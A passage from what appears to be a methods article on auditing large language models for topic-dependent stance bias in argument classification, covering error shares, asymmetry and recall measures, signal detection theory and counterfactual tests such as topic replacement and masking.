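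The two collections also use different labels for opinions given without reasons, so a model that labelled every unexplained condemnation of abortion "against" would be right on the tweets and wrong on the UKP sentences. The direction of its errors would therefore depend on the collection, even if it interpreted the text the same way in both.

The audit tested stance only on abortion, so it can't show whether the drift depends on the topic. The same benchmark also has tweets about feminism and atheism, and running the three models on those would show whether they avoid strong stances in general or only on abortion.

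### News articles about abortion

Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) compared several topics in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, but their task was less similar to argument classification. They asked four models (Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini) whether news articles leaned left, centre or right. All four models are now well behind the current generation.

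The researchers divided the errors into rightward ones, such as labelling a left-leaning article "right", and leftward ones. They calculated an asymmetry score, which is positive when rightward errors are more common, negative when leftward errors are, and zero when the two balance. A dagger in the table marks scores that differ significantly from zero.

| Topic | Articles | Qwen | DeepSeek | Gemini | GPT |
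|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 4,232 | 0.23† | 0.20† | 0.15† | 0.48† |
| Race | 421 | −0.52† | −0.49† | −0.61† | −0.09 |
| Immigration | 1,136 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.12† | 0.23† |
| LGBT | 282 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.21† | 0.27† |
| Abortion | 251 | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.12 | 0.20 |

No model has a significant asymmetry on abortion, partly because there were so few articles. Gemini scored −0.12 on both immigration and abortion, but only the immigration score is significant, because it is based on more than four times as many articles. GPT's score of 0.20 on abortion is not significant either, though it is as large as DeepSeek's significant score on elections. An asymmetry of 0.20 needs about 100 errors to reach the usual significance threshold. The abortion results don't rule out a moderate asymmetry, but they make one as large as those on race unlikely, since scores of around 0.5 would have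 been significant even with fewer than 30 errors.

On articles about abortion, only GPT made more rightward than leftward errors, while the other three models made slightly more leftward errors. One might expect rightward errors if the models associated abortion with opposition, since opposition to abortion is more common on the American right. However, an article's political leaning is not the same as its stance on abortion. A left-leaning outlet can report at length on abortion opponents' arguments, and a right-leaning one can report a court ruling without taking a side.

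The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting the error that dominates the UKP results. According to the methods section, Zhang and colleagues removed the centrist articles, so a model could not mistake one for a partisan article. That section mentions only elections, race and immigration, so it is unclear whether they also removed centrist articles about abortion.

The scoring is also flawed because it counts labelling a right-leaning article "centre" as a leftward error, but doesn't count labelling a left-leaning article "centre" as a rightward one. A model that often answers "centre" will therefore seem to lean left. Gemini was the most likely to give that answer, which may account for some of its negative scores.

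The contrast between elections and race is more informative, because the same scoring applied to both. Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini all made mostly rightward errors on elections and mostly leftward errors on race. This supports the idea that a model's errors can change direction with the topic. However, the two sets may have contained different proportions of left-leaning and right-leaning articles, and a set with more left-leaning articles gives a model more opportunities for rightward errors.

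The news experiment was too small and too different to resolve the conflict between the results for web sentences and tweets, so it is still unclear which way models lean on abortion, if at all. Anyone classifying texts about abortion has to measure the lean on their own texts.

### Further evidence on the other topics

The tweets and news articles do not cover the death penalty or the minimum wage. For the death penalty, the only other evidence comes from the 2025 version of the study by Pietroń and colleagues. When Llama wrongly found an argument in a sentence, it nearly always labelled the sentence as opposing the death penalty. Some models also had particular difficulty with arguments in favour of it.

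One of those arguments, that lower murder rates in places without the death penalty are "not evidence of the failure of deterrence", appears in both versions. In the 2025 version, its gold label is "for" and GPT-4 labelled it "against". The 2026 version describes DS70B as making the same mistake by overlooking the final negation, but gives the code as AN. Both descriptions imply FA, so AN is probably another mistake in the codes. The code matters because an FA error adds to the lean against the death penalty, while an AN error reduces it.

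Some errors on the death penalty do not lean toward opposition. Annotators labelled "I went in an innocent man and I came out an innocent man" as against the death penalty, but GPT-4 labelled it as no argument, treating it as only a personal experience. A model that automatically associated the topic with opposition should have easily labelled this sentence correctly.

The two versions together show that the lean on the death penalty extends beyond the three models in the 2026 table. But both use the UKP sentences and gold labels. If crowd workers often missed criticism of the death penalty in sentences without context, every capable model would appear to lean towards "against". A second dataset with its own annotators is needed to rule that out.

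Dubreuil and colleagues sorted debate posts by reading difficulty, using a formula based on sentence and word length, and balanced the posts for and against in each group. The models tended to associate support for marijuana with simple writing, but reading difficulty made little difference on abortion. This suggests that writing style can affect the label on one topic and not on another. It does not confirm a general lean towards "for" on marijuana, because the researchers compared groups of texts with each other. An auditor who finds a lean on marijuana should therefore check whether it is concentrated in the simplest sentences.

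No second dataset appears to have a comparable breakdown of errors for the minimum wage. The evidence for that lean is a single figure, 30.3%, which comes from one corpus, three models and a thesis that may itself have caused some of the errors.

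## Measuring a lean with class sizes taken into account

The 30.3% for the minimum wage is a share of all errors, so it depends partly on errors unrelated to a lean. Suppose a model labels 15% of the no-argument sentences on the death penalty "against" and 5% "for". On the full UKP corpus, that comes to about 312 NA errors and 104 NF errors. If the model also gets 10% of the arguments wrong, NA errors make up 54% of its errors. If it gets 40% of the arguments wrong, that share falls to 30%, even though the model labels the no-argument sentences the same way.

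The NA share also depends on how many of a topic's sentences have no argument, which is about 62% for abortion and 49% for cloning. If a model labeled 10% of the no-argument sentences "against" and 10% "for" on both topics, and got 20% of the arguments wrong, its NA share would be 31% on abortion and 25% on cloning. The difference would arise only because a larger share of the abortion sentences have no argument.

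### Class sizes and the direction of the errors

The table gives the class sizes from Stab and colleagues, ordered by how far "against" arguments outnumber "for" arguments. The last column estimates how often the three models in the error analysis made the topic's most common error when they labelled a no-argument sentence. This estimate assumes that the error shares published by Pietroń and colleagues cover all four prompts and every sentence the models labelled.

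| Topic | For | Against | No argument | "Against" per "for" | Most common error | Rate of that error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | 457 | 1,111 | 2,083 | 2.43 | NA | 17% |
| Nuclear energy | 606 | 852 | 2,118 | 1.41 | NA | 12% |
| School uniforms | 545 | 729 | 1,734 | 1.34 | NA | 10% |
| Abortion | 680 | 822 | 2,427 | 1.21 | NA | 13% |
| Cloning | 706 | 839 | 1,494 | 1.19 | NA | 15% |
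| Marijuana legalisation | 587 | 626 | 1,262 | 1.07 | NF | 15% |
| Minimum wage | 576 | 551 | 1,346 | 0.96 | NF | 12% |
| Gun control | 787 | 665 | 1,889 | 0.84 | NA | 15% |

The death penalty still has the highest rate, but abortion drops below gun control and cloning, and Pietroń and colleagues mention no bias on cloning. The large NA share on abortion came partly from its many neutral sentences. Without the two faulty runs of gpt-oss-120b, the rates for nuclear energy and school uniforms would rise to about 13% and 11%.

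The direction of the most common error roughly follows the balance of arguments. NA is the most common error in all five topics with clearly more arguments against than for, and the two topics where NF is most common are nearly balanced. Gun control is the exception, with more arguments for than against but NA still the most common error. With only eight topics, this pattern is weak evidence. If the two NF topics were chosen at random, both would be among the three topics with the lowest against-to-for ratios about 11% of the time.

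The balance of arguments also cannot directly produce NA errors. NA and NF errors both come from no-argument sentences, so a model has the same number of chances to make either, however many arguments there are on each side. Any link can only be indirect. A model might be more likely to label a sentence as against on topics where opposition is common. Or the annotators might have missed some arguments, and on the death penalty most of these would probably be against, like most of those they found.

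The number of errors on the arguments themselves, however, depends on class size. On the death penalty, there are 2.4 times as many "against" arguments as "for" arguments. A model that recognised both sides equally well would therefore make 2.4 times as many errors on "against" arguments, and a raw count would make it look poor at recognising opposition.

### The gpt-oss-120b figures on the death penalty

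Pietroń and colleagues examined gpt-oss-120b more closely because they suspected it of a topic-related bias. On the death penalty, they report that "for" arguments labelled "against" made up 37.7% "of all errors", while "against" arguments labelled "for" made up 21.2%. When the model misclassified a sentence that contained no argument, it labelled it "against" 66.7% of the time.

The phrase "of all errors" suggests that 37.7% of the model's mistakes were on "for" arguments and 21.2% on "against" arguments, which leaves 41.1% for no-argument sentences. Readers can check this against the study's detailed results. The model's accuracy on the topic averaged 78.5% over the four prompts, so it made about 785 errors per prompt.

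| Gold label | Share of errors | Errors | Sentences | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 37.7% | 296 | 457 | 35% |
| Against | 21.2% | 166 | 1,111 | 85% |
| No argument | 41.1% | 323 | 2,083 | 85% |

These recalls average 68%, but the average recall in the detailed results is 75%. When each prompt is checked separately, the implied average is still 2 to 18 points too low. The published accuracy and average recall also require a recall of at least 52% on "for" arguments, well above 35%. If the percentages counted only complete reversals and left out arguments that the model labelled "no argument", the implied recall would be even lower. The figures therefore cannot be shares of all errors on these runs. The researchers also combined the four answers by vote, but this check cannot cover the vote because they do not give its recalls by topic.

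The other possibility is that each percentage is a share of the errors within one class. Of the "for" arguments that the model got wrong, it would have labelled 37.7% "against" and the rest "no argument". Of the "against" arguments that it got wrong, it would have labelled 21.2% "for". The 66.7% is a percentage of this kind, so all three figures would be calculated the same way. These percentages do not show how many errors each class has, so they do not imply any particular recall. The published accuracies and recalls are compatible with this interpretation, but only the full table of counts could confirm it.

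An estimate that NA errors make up about 27% of gpt-oss-120b's mistakes on the death penalty should be dropped, because it assumes that the percentages are shares of all errors. If they apply within each class, the NA share could be anything up to about 48%. The apparent contrast with GPT-5.2 and DS70B, which seemed to make relatively more NA errors on this topic, is therefore also unsupported.

Even percentages within a class can mislead when the classes differ so much in size. For example, recalls of 70% on "for" arguments, 70% on "against" arguments and 85% on no-argument sentences would fit the published averages. The model would then mislabel about 52 "for" arguments as "against" and about 71 "against" arguments as "for". Reversals would make up a larger share of its mistakes on "for" arguments than on "against" arguments, yet most reversals would be from "against" to "for".

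The 66.7% should also be compared with the corpus, where 70.9% of the 1,568 death-penalty arguments are against. A model that found arguments where there were none, and then picked sides at random in proportion to the real arguments, would have answered "against" slightly more often than gpt-oss-120b did. gpt-oss-120b may still have a topic prior, since a model with one would pick sides in this way, but the 66.7% gives no sign of a prior more extreme than the corpus itself.

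### The asymmetry index

A simple measure of lean on neutral sentences is (NA − NF) / (NA + NF). It is +1 if every misclassified neutral sentence is labelled "against", −1 if every one is labelled "for", and 0 if the two errors are equally common. Both errors come from the same set of neutral sentences, so the measure doesn't depend on the number of arguments or the model's mistakes on them. Zhang and colleagues used the same formula for rightward and leftward errors on news articles.

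A binomial test checks whether chance could explain the result by calculating how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be if each error were equally likely to go either way. For gpt-oss-120b on the death penalty, the index is 0.33 because 66.7% of the misread sentences went one way and 33.3% the other. An index of that size reaches the usual significance threshold with about 35 errors, provided each comes from a different sentence. The model must have made far more than 35 of these errors unless nearly all its mistakes were on real arguments.

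The death penalty is the only topic for which the study gives enough information to calculate the index. Across topics, Pietroń and colleagues counted 2,310 NA errors and 2,032 NF errors in sentences with contrast words such as "but" and "however", which gives an index of 0.06. That suggests only a slight general tilt towards "against", so the 0.33 on the death penalty would be mostly specific to that topic. The comparison is rough because the 0.33 comes from a single model and from all kinds of sentences.

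To show that a model's lean depends on the topic, an auditor has to compare topics, because a significant index on one topic shows only that the model leans there. Suppose a model has an index of 0.33 on one topic and 0.20 on another, with 150 misread sentences on each. Both are significantly different from zero. But the standard error of the difference is about 0.11, so the gap of 0.13 could easily be due to chance, and the model may favour "against" whatever the topic.

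Plain opinions in the no-argument class can also skew the index, so an auditor should calculate it separately for these opinions and for sentences that take no side.

### Comparing recalls

For the arguments themselves, the equivalent measure is the recall gap, which is recall on "against" arguments minus recall on "for" arguments. A positive gap means that the model correctly identifies a larger share of "against" arguments than of "for" arguments. Each recall is a percentage of its own class, so having more arguments on one side does not create a gap.

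Class size still affects precision. The 2,000-sentence sample on the death penalty has 250 "for" arguments and 609 "against" arguments. If the true recall is about 70% on each, the gap between the two recalls has a margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points, most of it from the smaller class. Sampling more sentences at random would be an inefficient way to reduce the margin, because only about one in eight is a "for" argument.

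The recall gap should be read together with the rate of missed arguments, because a model can have low recall on "for" arguments by labeling them either "against" or "no argument". A model that misses statistics, as gpt-oss-120b often does, would have a recall gap on any topic where one side relies on statistics more than the other.

### A measure of size without direction

A different team from the one that tested GPT-5.6 on VAST has proposed a single number for this kind of bias. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, use the standard deviation of a model's recalls, which they call RStd. For K labels with recalls r₁ to r_K and an average recall of r̄, the formula is:

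RStd = √[ ((r₁ − r̄)² + … + (r_K − r̄)²) / K ]

RStd is zero if all the recalls are the same. Li and colleagues calculate it separately for each target (the person or topic a text is about) and average the results to get what they call "target preference bias".

RStd does not depend on class sizes, but it does not show the direction of a lean. With two labels, RStd is 20 points if recall is 50% for "for" and 90% for "against", and also if the recalls are reversed. A model that leaned strongly against the death penalty and just as strongly for the minimum wage would therefore have the same average RStd across the two topics as one that leaned equally strongly against both.

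With three labels, RStd can also be high when there is no lean. A model with recalls of 60% for, 60% against and 90% on no-argument sentences has equal recall on the two sides, yet its RStd is 14 points. If the recalls are instead 60%, 80% and 70%, the model recognises one side better than the other, but its RStd is only 8. This is a serious drawback for the UKP corpus, where the main difficulty is deciding whether a sentence is an argument at all.

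The same problem makes the published values hard to interpret. Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, both now long out of date, on three collections. The values below show the models' target preference bias when they were given only a description of the task.

| Collection | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 (tweets on six targets, including legal abortion) | 22.6 | 17.6 |
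| P-Stance (tweets about three US politicians) | 5.4 | 9.1 |
| VAST | 28.4 | 7.8 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's score is five times as high on VAST as on P-Stance. The model may have had stronger preferences on VAST's topics, but the difference could also arise because VAST, unlike P-Stance, has a neutral label. If the model was much better or worse at recognising neutral texts than texts that take a side, that alone would raise its score on VAST.

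Small samples also raise the score, because a standard deviation can't be negative, so random differences never cancel out. If a model had a true recall of 70% on both sides of every topic, with ten texts per side, its average RStd would be about 8 points by chance. This matters most for collections with many targets and few texts on each.

In their charts, Li and colleagues make a more informative comparison by subtracting each label's recall across all targets from its recall on one target. The result has a direction and excludes any tilt shared by all targets. For the UKP corpus, an auditor could calculate the recall gap on each topic and subtract the model's average gap over the eight topics. A model that always favours "against" would score close to zero on every topic, while one with a topic-dependent lean would score positive on some topics and negative on others.

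### Text and topic as separate terms

These measures describe a model's errors. To say what a topic prior would do to a particular label, a simple equation is useful:

log[P(for) / P(against)] = evidence in the text + topic term

P(for) and P(against) are the model's probabilities for the two sides, and the logarithm is natural. Positive values favour "for" and negative values favour "against". The topic term is the same for every sentence on a topic and is zero in a model without a topic prior.

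The equation follows from Li and colleagues' assumption that a model's observed answer is the product of an unbiased part and a bias part. They assume the unbiased part depends on the text and the target, and the bias part can come from the target or from the text's sentiment. Taking the logarithm of the ratio turns the product into a sum. This version of the equation keeps only the topic's contribution to the bias.

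If a model's topic term matched the balance of arguments in the corpus, its value for the death penalty would be the natural logarithm of 457/1,111, or −0.89. For the minimum wage it would be +0.04, which is too small to matter. The effect on the death penalty would depend on how clear the sentence being classified was.

| Evidence in the text | P(for) without a topic term | P(for) with a topic term of −0.89 |
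|---|---|---|
| Strongly for (+3) | 95% | 89% |
| Weakly for (+0.5) | 62% | 40% |
| None (0) | 50% | 29% |

The topic term changes the label of a weak argument for the death penalty but not of a strong one, and it determines the label when the text gives no evidence of stance. A test set of clear, forceful arguments could therefore miss a large topic term, so an audit needs plenty of borderline and neutral sentences.

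The equation covers only the choice of side. Detecting whether a text contains an argument at all needs a separate equation. A single label also cannot show how much the evidence and the prior each contributed, because weak evidence with a strong prior can produce the same label as strong evidence with no prior.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make uncertain yes-or-no judgements, separates two properties that accuracy combines. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well a classifier tells the two sides apart. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence it takes for the classifier to choose one side over the other.

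The theory assumes that each argument gives the classifier some amount of evidence, which varies around one average for "for" arguments and a lower average for "against" arguments. In the standard version both spreads follow a normal curve of the same width. The classifier answers "for" whenever the evidence exceeds c. Here z(p) stands for the point on a standard normal curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it:

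d′ = z(recall on "for") + z(recall on "against")

c = ½ × [z(recall on "against") − z(recall on "for")]

A positive c means the classifier leans towards "against", because it needs extra evidence before it answers "for". The table compares two invented classifiers that choose only between these two answers.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on "for" | 70% | 50% |
| Recall on "against" | 70% | 90% |
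| Accuracy with equal numbers of each | 70% | 70% |
| d′ | 1.05 | 1.28 |
| c | 0 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy on the UKP death-penalty arguments | 70% | 78% |
| Accuracy on the UKP minimum-wage arguments | 70% | 70% |

On balanced data the two classifiers have the same accuracy, because B's lean towards "against" offsets its better ability to tell the sides apart. If B kept its sensitivity and lost its lean, it would correctly classify about 74% of the arguments on each side. Low recall on one side can therefore result from too high a threshold for assigning that label, even when the classifier distinguishes that side's arguments fairly well.

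The criterion c and the topic term measure the same lean on different scales. Under the theory's assumptions, the topic term equals −c × d′. For classifier B this is −0.82, so B behaves as if there were about 2.3 arguments against for every argument in favour. An auditor could test for topic-dependent bias by calculating c for each topic and checking whether it varies more than would be expected by chance.

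The UKP corpus has a third label, which the auditor has to deal with before calculating d′ and c. One way is to use only the arguments that the model labelled as for or against, and to report separately how many it missed on each side. If the model misses many more arguments on one side, the ones it does label may be unusually clear, in which case c will understate the lean. Neutral sentences have no correct side, so recall can't be calculated for them and they need the asymmetry index.

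### Base rates can help accuracy and distort the reading

Classifier B does better than A on the death penalty because it leans toward "against". There are 1,111 arguments against the death penalty and only 457 for it, so "against" is usually the better guess when a sentence is unclear. For a classifier with B's sensitivity, a criterion of 0.69 gives the highest accuracy on these arguments. B's criterion is 0.64, so its lean is almost ideal if the only goal is accuracy on this collection.

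That is a rational use of base rates, like a doctor considering how common a disease is before interpreting an unclear test. But a stance label should show which side a text takes, and B's label depends partly on which side most other texts take. B mislabels half of the arguments for the death penalty, starting with the weaker ones, so a reader who used B to search for arguments in favour would miss them.

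The problem is worse when researchers use the labels to estimate the proportions of the two sides, because the labels already depend partly on an assumption about them. Suppose a researcher applies B to a new collection in which half of the arguments are for the death penalty. B would label 90% of the opposing arguments and 50% of the supporting ones "against", or 70% of the whole collection. If opinion had shifted since the old collection, the labels would hide much of the change. Classifier A's labels would split evenly here, but they too would give the wrong proportions for an uneven collection.

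Using base rates is also rational only if they match the corpus. None of the four prompts in the study included the number of arguments on each side, so any prior the models had must have come from elsewhere. On the death penalty, a prior towards "against" would match the corpus. But the models' most common error was towards "for" on marijuana legalisation, where arguments against are slightly more common, and towards "against" on gun control, where arguments for stricter laws are more common. If topic priors caused those errors, they favoured the less common side in this corpus and would make the models less accurate as well as leading them to misreport what the sentences say.

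## Experiments that change the topic or the text

If a model labels 17% of the neutral sentences on the death penalty "against", it may be biased toward that label on this topic, or the sentences may contain phrases that it would misclassify on any topic. Error counts cannot distinguish these explanations, but an auditor can test them by changing only the topic or only the text and checking whether the label changes.

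| Test | Procedure | Expected from a topic prior | Expected from misreading | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Replace the sentence with random words from texts on the topic | A steady preference for one side, which differs between topics | No steady preference, since there is nothing to interpret | The words themselves may favour one side |
| Reversed thesis | Keep the sentence and reverse the thesis | The label flips, just as it should | The label sometimes fails to flip, especially with negations | Cannot detect a topic prior |
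| Replaced topic | Keep the argument and change what it is about | The error changes or disappears with the topic | The same error on every topic | The argument may make less sense on the new topic |
| Rewritten text | Change the sentence so that it argues the other side | Labels follow rewrites towards the expected side but not away from it | Failures in both directions | Clear wording may overcome a prior |
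| Masked topic | Put a placeholder for the topic in the sentence and the thesis | The lean shrinks | The error remains | Other words may reveal the topic, and the argument may be lost |
| No reason given | Use sentences that mention the topic without giving a reason | Wrong labels favour the expected side of each topic | Wrong labels have no direction specific to the topic | People disagree about what counts as a reason |

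A model can label the same argument differently when it is given the same prompt again. Pietroń and colleagues gave nine of their ten models the same prompts three times, using a setting that adds some randomness to the answers. For models with more than 8 billion parameters, agreement between runs was typically above 0.8 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An auditor should therefore run each unchanged prompt several times to measure how many labels change without any edit to the topic or text.

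The informative sentences are those whose labels change with the topic. If 30 labels change and 22 of them move towards the expected side, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 2% of the time.

### Random words from the topic

This test comes from *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023). It was designed to measure domain-label bias, a preference for one label that comes from the vocabulary of a task. The paper's example is a model that sorts medical descriptions into "sick" and "healthy". Medical language mostly appears in writing about illness, so ordinary medical words push the model towards "sick", even when the patient is well.

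Fei and colleagues drew random words from the texts in a collection, as many as an average text contains, and asked the model to classify the result. They averaged the label probabilities over 20 such texts and compared them with the probabilities for random English words:

bias = ½ × Σ |P(label | random English words) − P(label | random words from the collection)|

The sum covers all the labels. On a collection of tweets for detecting hate speech, GPT-J gave "hate" and "neutral" about equal probability when the input was random English words. When the input was random words from the tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the two labels were almost equally common in the collection. The bias was therefore about 0.45.

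On the collections with the most domain-label bias, GPT-J rarely did better than random guessing. Larger versions of GPT-3 did no better than smaller ones on three such collections, and adding examples to the prompt did not help. Both models are out of date, but *Beyond Performance* (2024) found substantial label bias in the later Llama 2 models, including those trained to follow instructions. Its measure of imbalance between labels was at least 0.6 when the prompt had two examples or none, and about 0.4 with eight. That work covers label bias in general, and no published version of the random-word test appears to compare topics within a stance collection.

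An auditor using the test for that purpose should treat each topic as its own domain and record P(against) − P(for), because the formula above discards the direction of the bias. Most UKP arguments about the death penalty are against it, so a random draw of words would contain more of the opponents' vocabulary. Drawing equal numbers of words from each side reduces this problem.

A capable model should answer "no argument" to a jumble of words, so the auditor has to compare the probabilities of the other two labels or force the model to choose a side. A forced choice reveals a preference, but it does not show that the preference affects labels on real sentences. A single "empty" text such as "N/A" is a poor substitute for random words, because Fei and colleagues found that "N/A" pushed GPT-J towards "positive" on sentiment tasks.

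### Reversing the thesis

Yuan and colleagues expect an intelligent classifier to reverse its answer when the thesis is reversed, but a model with a strong topic prior would also do this perfectly. Suppose a model assumes that every text opposes the death penalty. It answers "against" to every text when the thesis is "The death penalty should be allowed", and "for" when the thesis is "The death penalty should be abolished". On 100 arguments for the death penalty and 100 against it, all 200 labels flip correctly, but the model mislabels the 100 arguments for the death penalty under both theses.

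The test can detect attachment to a label or difficulty with a particular wording. A model that favours the word "against" will use it too often under both theses. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave small models examples with swapped labels, such as praise for a film labelled negative, and found that the models could not adopt the new meanings. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) varied the answer that stood for "correct". Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts scored 0.754 when "0" meant correct, but 0.479 when "No" did. The larger Qwen2.5 14B varied much less, scoring 0.838 and 0.802.

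The wording of the reversed thesis can itself cause errors. *Stance Drift* (2026), which examined whether models preserve a position when they pass a message on, reports that propositions containing words like "ban" often coincided with flipped stances. This observation came from reading examples and was not tested separately. Still, an auditor should try several reversals, such as "should be abolished" and "is wrong".

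Running both theses shows whether a model answers "against" because of how it interprets the sentence or just because it favors the word, although it cannot reveal a prior. If a model answers "against" to the original thesis and "for" to its reverse, it consistently treats the sentence as opposing the death penalty. The other tests can then help explain why.

### Replacing the topic

The simplest replacement changes only the topic. In *TACAM*, Fromm, Faerman and Seidl (2019) did this for half of the arguments in their test set from the UKP corpus. They replaced the topic with a related term, such as "homicide" for the death penalty or "automation" for the minimum wage, and changed the gold label to "no argument". They also added such examples to the training data.

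The average macro-F1 of a network from Stab and colleagues fell from 0.47 to 0.36 after the change, and its score on the death penalty fell from 0.46 to 0.29. A model that Fromm and colleagues built on BERT, an early language model, scored 0.57 before the change and 0.56 after it. A classifier whose score drops sharply in this test is probably ignoring the topic, which is the opposite of a topic prior. *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning* (2022) describes the same fault in models that classify tweets well without using the target.

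The same procedure can reveal a topic prior if the auditor checks which side the wrong labels favour. Suppose a model classifies the same arguments about cloning twice, first with the thesis "death penalty" and then with "minimum wage". The correct label is "no argument" both times. If the wrong labels are mostly "against" with the death penalty and mostly "for" with the minimum wage, the sentences cannot explain the difference.

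The new topic has to be similar enough to be a challenge, but not so similar that the argument still applies. *TACAM* uses "social justice" as one replacement for the minimum wage, but an argument that higher wages reduce poverty is arguably relevant to both. To create neutral examples for their benchmark, Yuan and colleagues used a computed similarity score to pair claims with moderately similar arguments about something else, such as a claim about cancelling student debt with a comment on moral education.

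An auditor can also change the topic inside the sentence. To produce training data, *Robust Stance Detection* (2023) used a language model to turn texts on one subject into texts about wearing face masks, while keeping their structure and stance. The same method could be used in an audit. For example, an auditor could replace "the death penalty" in "There is no evidence that the death penalty reduces crime" with "stricter gun laws" or "legal marijuana". All three versions argue against the policy they mention. If a model often misclassifies sentences containing "no evidence", it should make mistakes on all three. If it tends to classify arguments about marijuana as supportive, most of its mistakes should be on the marijuana version.

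### Rewriting the text to argue the other side

In a 2024 study of stance bias, Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo alter texts just enough to reverse their stance on the same target. They used the results to train a correction model, but such pairs are also a good way to test whether a model's errors come from a prior about the topic or from misreading. A model with a prior against the death penalty would do well on the opposing version of each pair and worse on the supporting one, while misreading should cause errors on both.

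The rewrites must not make their stance too clear, because a topic prior mostly affects the labels of weak arguments. "The threat of execution may deter some murderers" is therefore a better test than a forceful defence of executions. However, *Stance Drift* found that models may mistake carefully qualified support for opposition, so the auditor should use equally cautious sentences on both sides. The auditor should also have people label the rewrites without knowing which side the writer intended.

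### Masking the topic words

Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and Søgaard (2021), in *Spurious Correlations in Cross-Topic Argument Mining*, trained BERT-based models on seven UKP topics and tested them on the eighth. They used LIME, which estimates how much each word contributes to a label. On average, 62.5% of the 20 most influential words on each topic were topic words such as "punishment" or "wage", rather than words that signal reasoning, such as "because".

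Models trained with all nouns, verbs and adjectives hidden had a macro-F1 of 0.481, compared with 0.642 for the unrestricted model. However, a model that could also see 67 of those words common to all eight topics outperformed the unrestricted model on two collections about other subjects (0.670 to 0.656 and 0.569 to 0.504). The topic vocabulary had improved performance on the UKP corpus but reduced it on the other two collections. These models learned from the corpus itself, so the result does not show that a prompted model relies on the same words.

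*COFT* (2026), a technique for reducing bias in models' reasoning, masks words in an existing model's input with a neutral placeholder, because deleting words disturbs the grammar and substituting other words introduces new associations. For stance classification, the placeholder also has to replace the topic in the thesis, as in "[TOPIC] should be allowed", because the thesis would otherwise still reveal the topic.

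Masking can also destroy the argument. Without the word "execution", the argument that an execution cannot be undone loses its point, and "no argument" may be the right answer. People should therefore label the masked sentences too, so that the auditor does not count a justified change in the model's answer as evidence of a prior. To preserve the argument, *Relative Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Pretrained Stance Bias in Stance Detection* (2024) masks only words unrelated to the topic.

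### Sentences that give no reason

Stab and colleagues examined 100 sentences that one of their own models had wrongly classified as arguments. Of these, 42 were off topic, and the other 58 were mostly background information or opinions without evidence. Both kinds are useful for testing, but they need separate counts because an opinion without evidence still takes a side.

An auditor can use one neutral template for every topic, such as "The committee will discuss the death penalty on Tuesday". Only the topic differs, so any difference in the labels must come from it. Such sentences may be so easy that a capable model labels them all correctly. Harder ones should contain emotive words but give no reason for or against the topic, such as "The state executed five prisoners last year". Several annotators should agree that each sentence takes no side before it enters the test.

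### What models do when a text gives no answer

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, ran a large experiment of this kind with names instead of topics, to test whether models label a person from the text or from prior information about someone with that name. They took the 1,000 most-viewed English Wikipedia articles about people over the year to October 2026 and removed five that were not about individuals, leaving 995.

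Each famous name had up to four control names. One shared its first name, one its surname, one differed by a single small edit, and one was an unrelated name matched for region and gender. The famous name and its controls appeared in identical short texts, so any difference between their labels had to come from the name.

Wang and Song told the models to label the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender using only what the text stated or clearly implied, and to answer "cannot determine" otherwise. Some texts contradicted the famous person's life, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others left out all four attributes and mentioned only something like joining a choir. They tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on 121,594 different prompts each.

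The models recognised 93% to 99% of the famous people, but none of them answered from memory when the text contradicted it. When the text didn't give a person's occupation, age or country, Claude and Gemini answered "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes answered from memory. It gave the remembered occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for famous names than for unrelated control names. The difference was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 points for country. For example, it concluded that Sheryl Crow worked in entertainment from a text that mentioned only her long walks and vegetable garden.

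Control names that shared only a first name or surname with a famous person did not have this effect. The effect on occupation was 30.7 points for people with sustained public attention and 7.3 points for those whose fame peaked in a single month. Of GPT-5.6 Luna's 359 unsupported labels, 354 were true of the famous person, so a researcher who checked them against an encyclopedia would have found almost no errors.

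Instructions that promised a bonus for every specific answer raised the occupation effect from 17.0 to 29.3 points, and those that threatened to remove inaccurate annotators raised it to 25.7. On job applications with little information, famous names raised Gemini's leadership ratings by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 0.22.

Wang and Song developed their predictions on 300 of the names and their controls, then tested them on the other 695. Of 30 predictions, 29 held up, and the exception was GPT-5.6 Luna's leadership ratings. But the texts were short and artificial, and each model answered each prompt only once.

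Two safeguards completely removed the effect on occupation, age and country: a reminder that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure, and replacing the name with a placeholder. The reminder made GPT-5.6 Luna too cautious about gender even where pronouns made it clear, and its accuracy there fell from 85.9% to 77.7%. Masking the name raised it to 100%. Wang and Song also compared each model's labels with and without masking, which doubles the number of queries but shows an auditor where a name changed the label.

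### From names to debates

A neutral sentence expresses no stance, while an argument for the death penalty contradicts a prior against it. If topics affected models the way names do, a model with that prior would often label neutral sentences about the death penalty as against it (NA errors), but would almost never label arguments for it as against it (FA errors). If the model had a prior in favor of the minimum wage, it would often label neutral sentences on that topic as for it (NF errors), but would almost never label arguments against it as for it (AF errors).

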